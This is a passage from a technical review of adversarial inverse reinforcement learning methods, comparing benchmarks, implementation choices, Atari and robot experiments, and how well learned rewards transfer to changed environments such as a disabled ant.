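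The benchmark uses seals, a companion set of environments that changes the standard robot tasks in two ways. The first change removes the early endings that cause survival bias on Hopper, Walker and Ant, so a fallen robot stays in the simulation until time runs out. An IRL algorithm is supposed to infer from the expert's behaviour that falling is bad, but an early ending reveals this.

The library's AIRL code enforces this rule by default, stopping with an error if it finds episodes of different lengths. The documentation warns that such episodes "can seriously confound evaluation". In the 2022 table, GAIL's returns on Ant, Hopper and Walker are 90% to 102% of the way to the expert's without any help from early endings, so survival bias can't fully explain its earlier success on these robots.

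The second change, which doesn't close a leak, always includes the robot's position in the observation. The robots earn reward mainly for moving forwards, and a network that receives the position before and after a step can calculate the distance moved directly. Including the position probably makes the true reward easier to represent, which matters more for reward recovery than for imitation.

Atari games can also leak information about the reward through the score on screen. The Atari versions in seals have episodes of constant length, but most still show the score, according to a copy of the project's description at Ecosyste.ms. In Seaquest, a reward network trained by regression had relied on the score digits. A discriminator could also use them to recognise the expert by its higher score, without learning anything about how it plays. The project's list of versions, HumanCompatibleAI's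 *Releases*, shows that the developers later added score masking for seven games.

### Small tasks that isolate one ability

A robot benchmark can reveal that AIRL failed on Walker but not why. Freire and colleagues designed the DERAIL tasks to test one ability at a time. Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm 15 times for 500,000 steps, mostly with default settings, and gave it as many steps of expert data. Besides the early-ending tasks that exposed GAIL's biases, the suite contains eight tasks:

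| Task | What the agent has to do | Ability tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Take a safe route instead of a gamble | Handling chance | The 2008 maximum-entropy method did badly and the causal version did well |
| NoisyObs | Reach the centre of a grid, given its position and 20 random numbers | Ignoring noise | Cloning was near-optimal, while one version of GAIL did badly |
| Branching | Make ten correct choices in a row | Exploration | Methods with demonstrations usually did well, while learning from comparisons struggled |
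| Parabola | Follow a random curve | Continuous actions | Cloning, one version of GAIL and the original AIRL code failed |
| LargestSum | Pick the half of a list of 50 numbers with the larger sum | Handling many inputs | Cloning matched the expert, but most other methods did not |
| InitShift | Start somewhere the expert never went | Coping with a new start | Every method that used demonstrations failed |
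| ProcGoal | Walk to a random goal in a large grid | Generalising to new positions | Cloning matched the expert, and most others did reasonably well |
| Sort | Put four numbers in order by swapping them | Learning a complex rule | Cloning failed, and most others did reasonably well |

The two AIRL implementations differed most on Parabola. An early version of the imitation library's code came close to the expert, while Fu's original code did worse than a random policy. Freire and colleagues didn't tune either version, so this isn't evidence of a bug in the original code. But two papers that used different versions as their baseline would have reached opposite conclusions about AIRL.

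InitShift is the closest of these tasks to a transfer test. The agent makes two left-or-right choices in a small tree, and only the four endpoints have rewards: +1, −1, −1 and +2, from left to right. The expert starts at the top, goes right twice and collects +2. The learner starts one step down on the left, where going left earns +1 and going right earns −1. The expert never visited this part of the tree, so the learner can't infer which way to go from the expert's trajectories.

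Methods with a state-action reward did worse than random here. The expert only ever went right, so these methods gave going right a high reward, which led the learner to −1. State-only methods couldn't reward the action itself, so they avoided this harmful generalisation, but they still lacked information about the left-hand endpoints and scored close to random.

On Sort, the state-action version of AIRL in the imitation library scored higher than the state-only version, although Freire and colleagues describe the true reward as state-only. They suggest that a state-action reward can make planning easier by rewarding the correct swap directly. If so, the version of AIRL whose reward is less likely to transfer can score higher on a test that measures only the policy.

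### How far implementation choices move the scores

Orsini and colleagues tested such details on a much larger scale. They wrote one adversarial imitation program with more than 50 settings and sampled combinations at random. After removing clearly bad options, they trained over 250,000 agents in the main experiment. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of its scores, which is about the score someone could expect from trying 13 random combinations and keeping the best.

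Observation normalisation, which rescales every input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, was one of the most important settings, though papers might not mention it. Its effect was often much larger than that of the reward formula or the RL algorithm, and it could improve or damage performance depending on the task. Calculating the mean from the expert's data rather than the learner's also had different effects on different robots.

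Settings also interacted. Without a method to stop the discriminator from overfitting, its best learning rate was 10⁻⁶, 100 to about 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. The rate mattered much less with dropout or some other common methods. Comparing these methods at a single learning rate could therefore make the wrong one look best. On the four easiest robots, though, tuned agents did very well without any such method.

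Orsini and colleagues also tested AIRL's two changes to the discriminator. Adding the policy's log-probability significantly reduced performance, mainly because it worked badly with SAC, an RL algorithm that learns from old data as well as new. The potential term made little difference. They acknowledge that Fu and colleagues introduced both changes to recover transferable rewards, not to speed up imitation. A researcher who tuned AIRL only for the policy's return might remove the parts meant to make its reward transferable.

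### Human demonstrations gave different answers

Most of these experiments used experts trained by RL. For two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand, Orsini and colleagues also had demonstrations from a human operator. The best choices changed with the source:

| Choice | Expert trained by RL | Human demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | AIRL's log D − log(1 − D) was best | GAIL's −log(1 − D) was best |
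| Discriminator's input | Including actions usually helped | Leaving actions out was better |
| Discriminator | Less need for protection against overfitting | Smaller networks and lower learning rates worked better |

Their explanation for the first difference is that the learner could not match the human's visits exactly, because the human could decide when the task was finished but the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps. With a perfect discriminator, AIRL's formula minimises a measure of difference that becomes infinite if the policy visits even one state the expert never visits. The measure behind GAIL's formula is always finite, so it may penalise the policy less severely when an exact match is impossible.

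Human operators also hesitate: someone who pauses before grasping the handle is usually idle in that state and occasionally acts, whereas an RL-trained policy's actions show small random variations. Scores are also a less reliable guide, because a learner would lose return by faithfully copying demonstrations that fall short of the task's goal. The door task gives its highest reward when the door is fully open, but a human might stop slightly earlier, and some of the hammer demonstrations may have failed altogether.

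Orsini and colleagues conclude that artificial demonstrations are not a good proxy for human ones, but they warn against drawing general conclusions from two tasks. Part of the difference may come from how this dataset handled the end of an episode. Still, an RL-trained expert may be an easier case than a human and may also lead researchers to prefer the wrong algorithm.

### Running AIRL on pixels

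Video games are harder for AIRL because their observations are larger. The usual input for an Atari game is four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for the simulated humanoid. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) first made only the changes AIRL needed to run. They used convolutional networks, which are designed for images, for both the policy and the reward, added support for discrete actions such as button presses, and replaced TRPO with PPO. They called this version CNN-AIRL, and it never did better than random play on Atari.

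They then made three further changes:

1. They trained the discriminator on the learner's last several batches of play instead of only the latest 1,024 steps. They write that AIRL had left this out, although Fu and colleagues' paper describes something similar.
2. They rescaled the learned reward after each discriminator update to keep its mean and spread constant, because PPO's value estimates depend on earlier versions of the reward. Shifting the mean is safe only if all episodes have the same length.
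3. They compressed each image into a short list of numbers before passing it to the reward network. The policy still received the full image, since it could practise as much as it liked, whereas the reward network had to learn from a few demonstrations.

Ordinary autoencoders, which learn to compress an image and reconstruct it, often lost small objects such as the ball in Pong. Simple games use only a few colours, so Tucker and colleagues designed a network that assigned each pixel to one of a small number of colour classes. This kept the ball much sharper.

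The experts were PPO policies trained on each game's own reward, and the IRL algorithm received eight trajectories. In Catcher, a simple game in which the agent earns +1 for catching a block with a paddle and −1 for missing it, the best versions did about as well as the expert. Most of the improvement came from the larger discriminator dataset. Compression didn't help, and state-only and state-action rewards gave similar results, but all versions varied a lot between runs.

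Enduro, an Atari racing game, was much harder. The expert scored over 400 points, while plain CNN-AIRL scored zero, the same as a random policy. The improved versions scored some points but stayed far below the expert. Their policies had learned to accelerate and steer along the road, but not to avoid other cars.

Tucker and colleagues tested whether the discriminator was overfitting by showing it new trajectories from the same expert. A discriminator that had memorised the original eight would wrongly attribute the new ones to the learner. More data reduced this error in both games. In Enduro, 1,024 compressed frames gave a lower error than over 16,000 raw frames. Yet the larger dataset improved the policy more than compression did, so overfitting was probably not the only problem.

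### Space Invaders and BattleZone

Zhan and colleagues returned to Atari with a method that changes AIRL's potential term. In AIRL, the term uses the potential of whichever next state happened to occur, which causes trouble when the dynamics involve chance. Zhan and colleagues train a model of the dynamics and use the average potential over the next states it predicts:

f(s, a) = g(s, a) + γ · E[h(s')] − h(s)

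This matches the form of the expert's log-probability, which also doesn't depend on the sampled next state. However, g now depends on the action, so AIRL's proof that the reward can be uniquely separated from the potential doesn't apply. The method also uses the learned model to generate extra training data for the policy.

The expert was trained for 400,000 steps with DreamerV2, an RL algorithm that learns a model of the game. Each IRL method received ten of the expert's trajectories and also trained for 400,000 steps. The games sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, which made them partly random.

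| Method | Space Invaders | BattleZone |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 445.5 | 22,300 |
| CNN-AIRL | 148.0 | 1,200 |
| Zhan and colleagues' method | 323.0 | 14,400 |

The new method earned 73% of the expert's return in Space Invaders, compared with 33% for CNN-AIRL, and 65% in BattleZone, compared with 5%. The table doesn't include a random policy's score, so it is hard to tell whether CNN-AIRL learned anything. The plain version of CNN-AIRL learned nothing in Tucker and colleagues' tests, and Zhan and colleagues, who describe the method only briefly, mention the convolutional network but not the later improvements.

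The step limit also favoured the new method. CNN-AIRL was designed around PPO, which discards old data and needs far more training steps than methods that reuse it. Zhan and colleagues gave AIRL ten times as many steps as their own method on the larger robots, but the same number on Atari. The Atari result is good evidence that the new method learns faster, but weaker evidence about which method would do better with more training. They tested only two games because of limited computing power, and the scores in Space Invaders varied widely.

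All the Atari scores are returns of the generator policy. Return is poor evidence that a method recovers the reward more closely, although Zhan and colleagues interpret similar results on robots with random disturbances as a sign that theirs does. On Hopper with disturbances and 100 demonstrations, plain AIRL's best return was 2,790 while the expert averaged 1,490, so a high return there did not even require close imitation. AIRL had also matched the expert in the point maze with a reward that was useless for training a new policy. A frozen Atari reward would probably be no better for training one, since new policies trained on the Seaquest and Breakout rewards learned by regression did much worse than those trained on the true rewards.

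## Later methods on the shifted maze and the disabled ant

State-only AIRL almost solved the shifted maze in its original experiment, but on the disabled ant its learned reward produced only 41% of the return obtained with the true reward. Later papers attribute this shortfall to different causes, including a policy that copied the expert too narrowly, a discriminator that forgot earlier mistakes and an unsuitable RL algorithm. Most report large gains, but they often changed several things at once.

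### Empowerment and a reward that depends on the action

Qureshi and colleagues wanted a reward that could penalise large torques, so they let it depend on the action. In AIRL, such a reward tends towards log π_E and fails when the environment changes. Their method, EAIRL, tries to prevent this with *empowerment*, a measure of how much the agent's choice of action affects the next state:

Φ(s) = max I(a; s' | s)

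Here I is the mutual information between the action and the next state, and the maximum is taken over ways of choosing the action. If four actions lead to four different states, the empowerment is log 4 = 1.39. At a dead end where every action has the same result, the empowerment is 0.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a simulated ant, so EAIRL estimates it. One network, q(a | s, s'), learns to guess which action took the agent from s to s'. If actions have distinct results, q gives the action taken a much higher probability than the policy π did. A second network, Φ(s), learns the typical size of this difference by minimising

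ℓ = |log q(a | s, s') − log π(a | s) − Φ(s)|

EAIRL uses Φ in place of AIRL's free potential h, so the discriminator contains f(s, a, s') = r(s, a) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s). It also subtracts a multiple of ℓ from the policy's reward. Qureshi and colleagues derive from this that the policy receives a bonus for entering states with high empowerment. Their derivation drops the absolute-value bars, so it holds only when log q is larger than log π + Φ.

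They argue that a policy trained only to match the expert settles into narrow behaviour, which makes it harder to learn a general reward. The empowerment term is meant to stop the policy settling too early. They don't prove that the resulting reward is disentangled, and the fork with two doors from the AIRL section is a counterexample. Cells L and R both leave the agent with no choice, so both have zero empowerment, and the potential is the same at both even though L is worth more. For the discriminator to reach 1/2, the reward for going left must then exceed the reward for going right by 1. After the doors swap, a policy retrained on this reward still goes left 73% of the time, as it did with state-action AIRL.

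EAIRL nevertheless transferred well in their experiments. The experts were TRPO policies, and each score is a mean over five runs. In the shifted maze, EAIRL scored −7.01, compared with −8.07 for state-only AIRL and −4.98 for RL on the true reward. The gain over state-only AIRL was larger on the disabled ant, where EAIRL scored 348.4, or 81% of the 432.7 that RL reached on the true reward. State-only AIRL reached 41% and state-action AIRL 11%.

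A stronger RL algorithm probably doesn't explain this, because every method seems to have trained its policies with TRPO. Letting the reward depend on the action doesn't explain it on its own, since state-action AIRL did worst. EAIRL differs from state-action AIRL in the penalty on the policy, the form of the potential, and the use of a slowly updated copy of Φ for the next state. Qureshi and colleagues report no run that removes only one of these differences.

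The settings also differ. The penalty had a weight of 1 for learning rewards to transfer and 0.001 for testing imitation, while AIRL ran with its published settings. So the experiment is good evidence that the full method helped on the ant, but not that empowerment was the reason.

### Matching the states the expert visits

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) went back to a state-only reward but dropped AIRL's special discriminator. It compares how often the expert and the learner visit each state and ignores their actions, so it can learn from recordings without actions or from a written description of how often an agent should be in each state.

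A separate network holds the reward r_θ(s), and the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Train the policy on the current reward with SAC, which includes an entropy bonus with weight α.
2. Train an ordinary discriminator D to tell the expert's states from the learner's, and convert its output into the ratio u = D / (1 − D). This estimates the expert's visit frequency for a state divided by the learner's.
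3. Compute how a chosen divergence between the two sets of frequencies changes with the reward's parameters.
4. Adjust the reward slightly in the direction that lowers the divergence.

The main theorem supplies the gradient for the third step:

gradient = (1 / αT) · cov( Σₜ h(u(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ) )

The covariance is over the learner's T-step trajectories. The function h is −u for the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which mainly penalises the learner for missing states that the expert visits. It is 1 − log u for the reverse KL divergence, which mainly penalises the learner for visiting states that the expert avoids, and −log(1 + u) for the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

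A covariance appears because raising the reward in one state makes the agent favour whole trajectories that pass through it. The agent then also visits the other states on those trajectories more often.

Suppose the learner enters L and R equally often at the fork, while the expert enters L 73.1% of the time. With the forward KL divergence and α = 1, h is −1.462 for L and −0.538 for R, and averages −1. The gradient with respect to the reward at L is 0.5 × (−1.462) − 0.5 × (−1) = −0.231, and for R it is +0.231. A gradient descent step therefore raises the reward at L and lowers it at R.

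Once the learner matches the expert, u is 1 everywhere, so the covariance is zero and the reward stops changing. GAIL's reward becomes flat at this point. In f-IRL the discriminator also becomes flat, but the reward network keeps its values.

f-IRL also does not need a learned potential. AIRL needs one because its discriminator compares individual actions, so f must include their later consequences. In f-IRL, RL computes those consequences from the reward.

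The proof uses the trajectory formula of the 2008 maximum-entropy model, which gives too much weight to lucky runs when the dynamics involve chance. The implementation makes further approximations. SAC trains for only ten episodes between reward updates, starting from the previous policy. Half the trajectories used to estimate the covariance come from the expert, because the learner's trajectories give little useful signal early in training. Including the expert's trajectories biases the gradient until the learner matches the expert.

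### Training new policies on f-IRL's rewards

Ni and colleagues tested their rewards by retraining SAC from scratch in the original environment. The experts were also SAC policies, and each method received one expert trajectory. The table gives returns as a share of the expert's, and the f-IRL figures are averages over its three divergences.

| Method | Policy measured | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
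|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL | from the IRL run | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| f-IRL | retrained | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | from the IRL run | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | retrained | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| AIRL | from the IRL run | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| AIRL | retrained | not tested | not tested | −0.03 | not tested |

The retrained policies did about as well as the original ones, whereas in the point maze AIRL's final rewards were useless for training. Survival bias cannot explain the HalfCheetah result, because those episodes never end early.

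However, maximum-entropy IRL did just as well with the same RL algorithm and the same kind of reward network. This comparison serves as an ablation of the new gradient and gives little reason to think that the gradient made the rewards reusable. The cause is more likely to be something the two methods share, either the separate state-only reward network or the SAC policy that keeps training on it. SAC alone is not enough, because the AIRL baseline also used it.

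We can learn little about AIRL's rewards from its row in the table. Ni and colleagues report that AIRL performed badly "even after tremendous tuning", and the only AIRL reward they used for retraining came from a run that had reached 19% of the expert's return.

For the disabled ant, they used Fu and colleagues' code and a SAC expert, and retrained with SAC. They give the number of demonstrations as 16 in one place and 32 in another. f-IRL scored 141.1 and maximum-entropy IRL 145.5, so the new gradient again didn't improve the score. They couldn't reproduce AIRL's published ant score, so they copied 130.3 from Fu and colleagues' paper. Their figure for the true reward, 315.5, also comes from that paper, which used TRPO. SAC might have scored more on the true reward. If so, f-IRL achieved a smaller share of the attainable return than these figures suggest.

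Their GAIL score for the ant, −29.9, is a copying error. Fu and colleagues report −29.9 for the maze and, in the same row, −58.8 for the ant.

In an appendix, Ni and colleagues report a much higher ant score of 232.5 for f-IRL and attribute the increase to more demonstrations. But this score comes from the best single run with up to 50 trajectories, and they left the other methods' scores unchanged. Picking the best run could account for some or all of the difference.

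Two further tests had no hidden reward to recover. In one, f-IRL had to move a two-jointed arm so that its fingertip positions matched a specified distribution. The forward KL and Jensen–Shannon versions of f-IRL came closer to that distribution than the adversarial baselines did.

The other test used a learned reward to help exploration. A point starts in one corner of a square room and earns 1 for reaching a tiny area in the opposite corner, or 0.1 for reaching either of the other two. SAC alone always ended up in a 0.1 corner. Ni and colleagues learned a reward for spreading visits evenly over the room and added it as a potential, which cannot change the optimal policy. SAC then did better over a wide range of settings. Maximum-entropy IRL learned a similar reward here too.

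### The choice of RL algorithm

AIRL may have failed with SAC in these experiments because of the settings used. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran AIRL with SAC on Swimmer, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, using SAC experts. They updated the policy several times for each discriminator update to limit overfitting. This version learned faster than AIRL with PPO and came close to the expert's performance.

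They nevertheless argue that SAC spoils the reward. According to their theorem, if r is the true state-only reward, AIRL with SAC recovers

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) + γα · E[log π(a' | s')]

where π is the expert's policy. The last term depends on how the expert behaved in the old environment, so the reward would not be disentangled. Without SAC's entropy bonus, they say, the term disappears.

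I don't think the proof supports this. It treats the expert as optimal without an entropy bonus and the learner as optimal with one. If each state has one best action, an expert without the bonus takes it with probability 1, so log π is 0 and the extra term vanishes. If the expert maximises the same entropy bonus as SAC, as a SAC-trained expert roughly does, the term appears on both sides and cancels. The term remains only when the expert's randomness does not match SAC's bonus.

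AIRL's reward for the policy, f − log π, already contains an entropy bonus, so using PPO does not avoid it. SAC adds a second bonus, which pushes the learner to be more random than the expert. This might distort the reward, but through a different mechanism from the one in the theorem.

The experiments are more useful than the theorem. Zhang and colleagues learned rewards with PPO or SAC inside AIRL, then retrained with PPO or SAC in the changed environment, and compared all four combinations. They used five transfers: three between point mazes, one from the ordinary ant to the disabled ant, and one to an ant with legs twice as long.

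Learning the reward with PPO and retraining with SAC, which Zhang and colleagues call PPO-AIRL + SAC, came close to SAC on the true reward in all five. Using PPO for both also did well in the basic maze but fell behind elsewhere. Both combinations that learned the reward with SAC did badly. Zhang and colleagues show these results only as learning curves, so there is no score to compare with 130.3 or 348.4.

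When SAC was used for retraining, the reward learned with PPO did better, so the choice of algorithm inside AIRL affected the reward itself. A stronger RL algorithm also explains part of the gain, because retraining on the same PPO-learned reward worked better with SAC on the ant. AIRL's original ant score may therefore understate how good its reward was, since that reward was optimised with TRPO.

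However, the transferred reward may differ slightly from the one in the original experiment. In Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode, the new policy trains on AIRL's full reward, including the potential, whereas Fu and colleagues kept only g. Keeping the potential should be harmless in theory, because the program computes it from the actual next state, and may make retraining easier.

The good results held for different amounts of expert data and for six versions of each reward, saved at different times late in training. But rewards saved from a single run can all benefit from the same lucky start, so testing six of them is a weaker check than repeating the whole procedure.

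Why SAC harms AIRL's reward is still unclear. SAC differs from PPO in both its reuse of old data and its entropy bonus. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues tried TD3, which reuses old data but has no entropy bonus. Its returns in the training maze varied too much between runs to settle the question. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which shares two authors with that work, instead attributes poor transfer to the training variance of RL algorithms. It recommends PPO for learning the reward because PPO trains on data from the current policy.

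f-IRL is evidence against a general problem with SAC. Its rewards, and those of maximum-entropy IRL, worked for retraining although SAC trained the policy throughout. The trouble is probably specific to how SAC and AIRL's discriminator interact.

### Hiding the dynamics from the discriminator

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, tried to make GAIL's discriminator reusable as a reward. They identified two problems. The discriminator can learn to predict the next state from the state and action, so its output may include a potential that is valid only under the old dynamics. It also loses the ability to recognise the poor policies from early in training.

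They demonstrated the forgetting on HalfCheetah by saving discriminators throughout a GAIL run and applying them to data from another policy as it trained on the true reward. Early discriminators could distinguish the poor behaviour from the expert's, but the final ones could not, and they assigned more reward to low-return behaviour than to high-return behaviour.

Their method, DARL, saves a discriminator every five iterations, or 100 over 500 iterations, and averages the rewards from all of them. The earlier one-step task, where the expert prefers A to B and B to C, shows how averaging can help. Averaging GAIL's rewards from the untrained, partly trained and matched stages gives 0.89 for A, 0.82 for B and 0.34 for C, which is the right order. The margin between A and B is small, so a different choice of saved discriminators could reverse their order.

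To hide the dynamics from the discriminator, DARL first passes the state and action through separate encoders. Another network is trained to predict the next state from the encoded values. The encoders learn to make this network fail on the real next state and succeed on next states taken at random from other transitions. A weight η controls the strength of this objective. The reward can still depend on the action.

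This can remove too much, because consecutive states on a simulated robot are nearly the same, so hiding the next state also hides much of the current one. Luo and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to the weight η, and used values from 0.0003 on Hopper and Walker to 1 on Ant. Choosing η could be difficult for someone who doesn't know the true reward.

They trained experts with PPO and recorded eight trajectories from each. For the transfer test, they varied gravity randomly between 5.3 and 18 metres per second squared (Earth's is 9.8). They then counted how often the learned and true rewards agreed on whether a policy had improved from one PPO iteration to the next.

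| Reward | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| GAIL | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Guessing would give a score of 0.5. The AIRL baselines had imitated well in the original environments. On Ant, for example, the state-only and state-action generator policies scored 2,719 and 3,139, against 2,958 for the expert. But the AIRL rewards failed to train new policies after the change in gravity. The agreement scores aren't fully independent of that failure, because Luo and colleagues calculated each reward's score on the policies that reward produced.

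Every method trained its policies with PPO, so the RL algorithm doesn't explain DARL's advantage. Luo and colleagues also tested the two components separately. With η set to 0, a policy trained on the reward did well on HalfCheetah under normal gravity but learned nothing under changed gravity. Saving more discriminators generally helped in both cases. These tests give better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the EAIRL or f-IRL experiments do.

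However, changing gravity is an easier test than disabling legs, because the old gait may still work. On the gravity test, DARL did at least as well as a GAIL policy transferred without retraining. When Luo and colleagues also changed the joint damping, DARL's ant did much worse than the transferred GAIL policy.

### Which ant scores are comparable

The table below includes only the ant with two disabled front legs. The share is a method's return divided by the return listed for RL on the true reward.

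| Source | Method | Reward | RL used to learn the reward, then retrain | Return | True reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | AIRL | state-only | TRPO, TRPO | 130.3 | 315.5 | 41% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | AIRL | state-only | TRPO, TRPO | 175.5 | 432.7 | 41% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | AIRL | state-action | TRPO, TRPO | 46.1 | 432.7 | 11% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | EAIRL | state-action | TRPO, TRPO | 348.4 | 432.7 | 81% |
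| Ni and colleagues | Maximum-entropy IRL | state-only | SAC, SAC | 145.5 | 315.5 (copied) | 46% |
| Ni and colleagues | f-IRL | state-only | SAC, SAC | 141.1 | 315.5 (copied) | 45% |
| Ni and colleagues | f-IRL, best run | state-only | SAC, SAC | 232.5 | 315.5 (copied) | 74% |
| Zhang and colleagues | PPO-AIRL + SAC | state-only in the theory | PPO, SAC | curves only | curves only | close to the true reward |

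Of the methods with published averages, EAIRL has the highest, at 348.4. This is below the 432.7 that TRPO reached on the true reward in Qureshi and colleagues' version. The true reward achieved only 315.5 in the original paper, so the environments or the training must have differed. Returns are therefore safest to compare within one paper. The shares are a rougher guide across papers, though state-only AIRL reached 41% in both, which is reassuring.

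f-IRL's small lead over AIRL is harder to interpret, since the AIRL figure comes from another paper with a different expert and RL algorithm.

Other papers use robots with similar names:

- *oIRL* (2020) has an "Amputated Ant" with one shortened leg. AIRL scored 134.3 on it, which looks like a replication of the original 130.3 but comes from a different robot.
- *OPIRL* (2021) also has an "Amputated Ant", but shortens both front legs. Its AIRL baseline had a negative average return in all three transfer tasks.
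- The "Big Ant" in *oIRL* and the "Ant-Lengthened" in Zhang and colleagues' experiments both have legs of double length. AIRL scored −11.6 on the Big Ant.
- Luo and colleagues' Ant has all its legs, and only the physics around it changes.

Two more papers use the original kind of environment change. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that its reward helps new policies in AIRL's transfer environments, although Zhang and colleagues cite the paper as an example of poor transfer with SAC. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) transfers rewards to an ant with two disabled legs and uses f-IRL as a baseline. The paper's imitation results on the ordinary ant suggest that a state-only reward need not reduce performance as much as it did in AIRL. The state-only version scored between 4,498 and 4,675, and the state-action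 version between 4,984 and 5,190.

The 2024 curves appear to be the most recent results on AIRL's two tasks. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses randomly generated mazes instead, including some with no route to the goal. It measures the worst loss over a set of dynamics, so a reward cannot do well just because it suits one change to a wall.

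## Why retraining on a learned reward fails, and what repairs it

AIRL failed to train new policies in the point maze. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of failure on simulated robots and designed a method to repair it.

The experts were PPO policies trained for 50 million steps on the Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid robots, and the IRL algorithm was given 100 trajectories from each expert. The baseline was GAIL with some common improvements, including a penalty on the discriminator's gradients. The discriminator received only states, not actions.

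After the IRL run, Sapora and colleagues trained a new policy on the final reward in the same environment. On Ant the new policy's return was negative, and on the other robots it stopped improving well short of the expert. They suspect that these policies were stuck and might never have reached the expert's level with any amount of training.

In the AIRL transfer experiments, the only rewards that still worked after the dynamics changed were state-only. Here, retraining failed even though the reward was state-only and the dynamics had not changed. A state-only reward function cannot favor a particular action in a state, such as going right, but it can still assign the wrong reward to that state.

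Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, made the problem easier by hiding only part of the reward. They trained a SAC expert to move a simulated robot arm to a target while keeping its hand at a set speed. They gave an AIRL-based algorithm 60,000 trajectories and the reward for reaching the target, so it had to learn only the speed preference. The generator policy moved at about the right speed, but a new policy trained on the final learned reward did not, even with the same task and target. The result was the same for a second preference, about the size of the actions, although the network received the actions directly as input.

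The learned speed reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one. When the algorithm learned from several tasks at once, the correlation rose to 0.88 on an unseen task. The low correlation alone is weak evidence that the learned reward is wrong, because AIRL's output can include potential shaping. But shaping should not stop a new policy from learning the behaviour, so it probably doesn't explain why retraining fails. SAC may also contribute to the failure, since Zhang and colleagues found that it harmed AIRL's rewards.

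Retraining can also work when the generator policy does badly, so a weak generator policy does not imply a useless reward. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) studied Arctic shipping and compared AIRL with PEMIRL, a related method that infers a hidden context behind the demonstrations. New PPO agents trained on either frozen reward reached unfamiliar destinations in about 59% of episodes, against 9% for random actions and 4% for PEMIRL's own generator policy. However, reaching the destination is a looser test than earning a high return, and the new agents took less direct routes.

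### Small policy updates and full retraining

Sapora and colleagues describe IRL as a game between a reward f and a policy π:

min over π, max over f:  J(π_E, f) − J(π, f)

J is a policy's return under the reward f, and π_E is the expert. The reward player looks for a reward under which the expert's return is higher than the learner's, and the policy player tries to close that gap.

A *dual* method trains the policy to completion after every reward update. Ziebart's 2008 algorithm does this with soft value iteration. A *primal* method, such as GAIL or AIRL, alternates between small updates to the reward and the policy.

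A dual method therefore runs something like a retraining test after every reward update. If the new policy can exploit an error in the reward, it will, and the next update corrects the error. A primal method instead continues training the existing policy, which may never reach the states where the reward is wrong.

Primal methods are popular because they need much less simulation than dual methods. With Sapora and colleagues' settings, the program updated the reward 2,441 times, once every 20,480 simulated steps, for a total of 50 million steps. A dual method that made as many updates and trained a policy for 50 million steps each time would need 122 billion steps.

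A corridor with cells numbered from −5 on the left to 5 on the right shows how a primal method can go wrong. The agent starts at 0, and the expert walks to cell 5 and stays there. An untrained learner goes left about half the time, so the discriminator soon gives the left-hand cells a low reward, say −1, and the learner stops visiting them. From then on, neither the expert's data nor the learner's includes those cells.

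The discriminator keeps changing, however, as it picks up smaller differences on the right, such as the learner pausing at cell 3. One network produces all the rewards, so these updates can also change the rewards on the left. Suppose cell −2 ends up with a reward of 0.4 and cell 5 with 0.3. The generator policy always walks right, so this doesn't affect it. A new policy starts with random steps, finds cell −2 long before cell 5, and learns to stay at cell −2. Exploring the rest of the corridor would not help, because cell −2 has the highest learned reward.

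Luo and colleagues demonstrated this forgetting on HalfCheetah. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) also criticises adversarial rewards for changing throughout training and for varying too sharply between similar inputs. It replaces them with a fixed reward.

Small policy updates cannot fully explain the failure. Ni and colleagues also kept training the same policy between reward updates, yet new policies trained on f-IRL's rewards came close to the expert.

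### Making the discriminator remember early mistakes

Sapora and colleagues call their repaired algorithm IRL++. It keeps the small policy updates but makes three main changes.

The first repair is to keep training the discriminator on a buffer of trajectories from all past policies. In the corridor, the early visits to the left would stay in the data, so the discriminator could not raise the reward there without increasing its loss. Fu and colleagues had used a shorter buffer for the same reason. Kostrikov and colleagues also trained their discriminator on old data, but mainly to reduce the amount of simulation.

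A buffer can also stop an ordinary discriminator from becoming flat when the learner matches the expert. In the earlier one-step task, the expert takes actions A, B and C 80%, 15% and 5% of the time. If the buffer holds equal amounts of data from the untrained, partly trained and matched learners, the three actions make up 61%, 18% and 21% of it. The best discriminator then outputs 0.57 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.19 for C, which ranks the actions correctly.

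The second change is to train five learners and five discriminators, each discriminator on data from one learner, and average the discriminators' rewards. If one discriminator mistakenly gives cell −2 a reward of 0.4, the other four probably will not.

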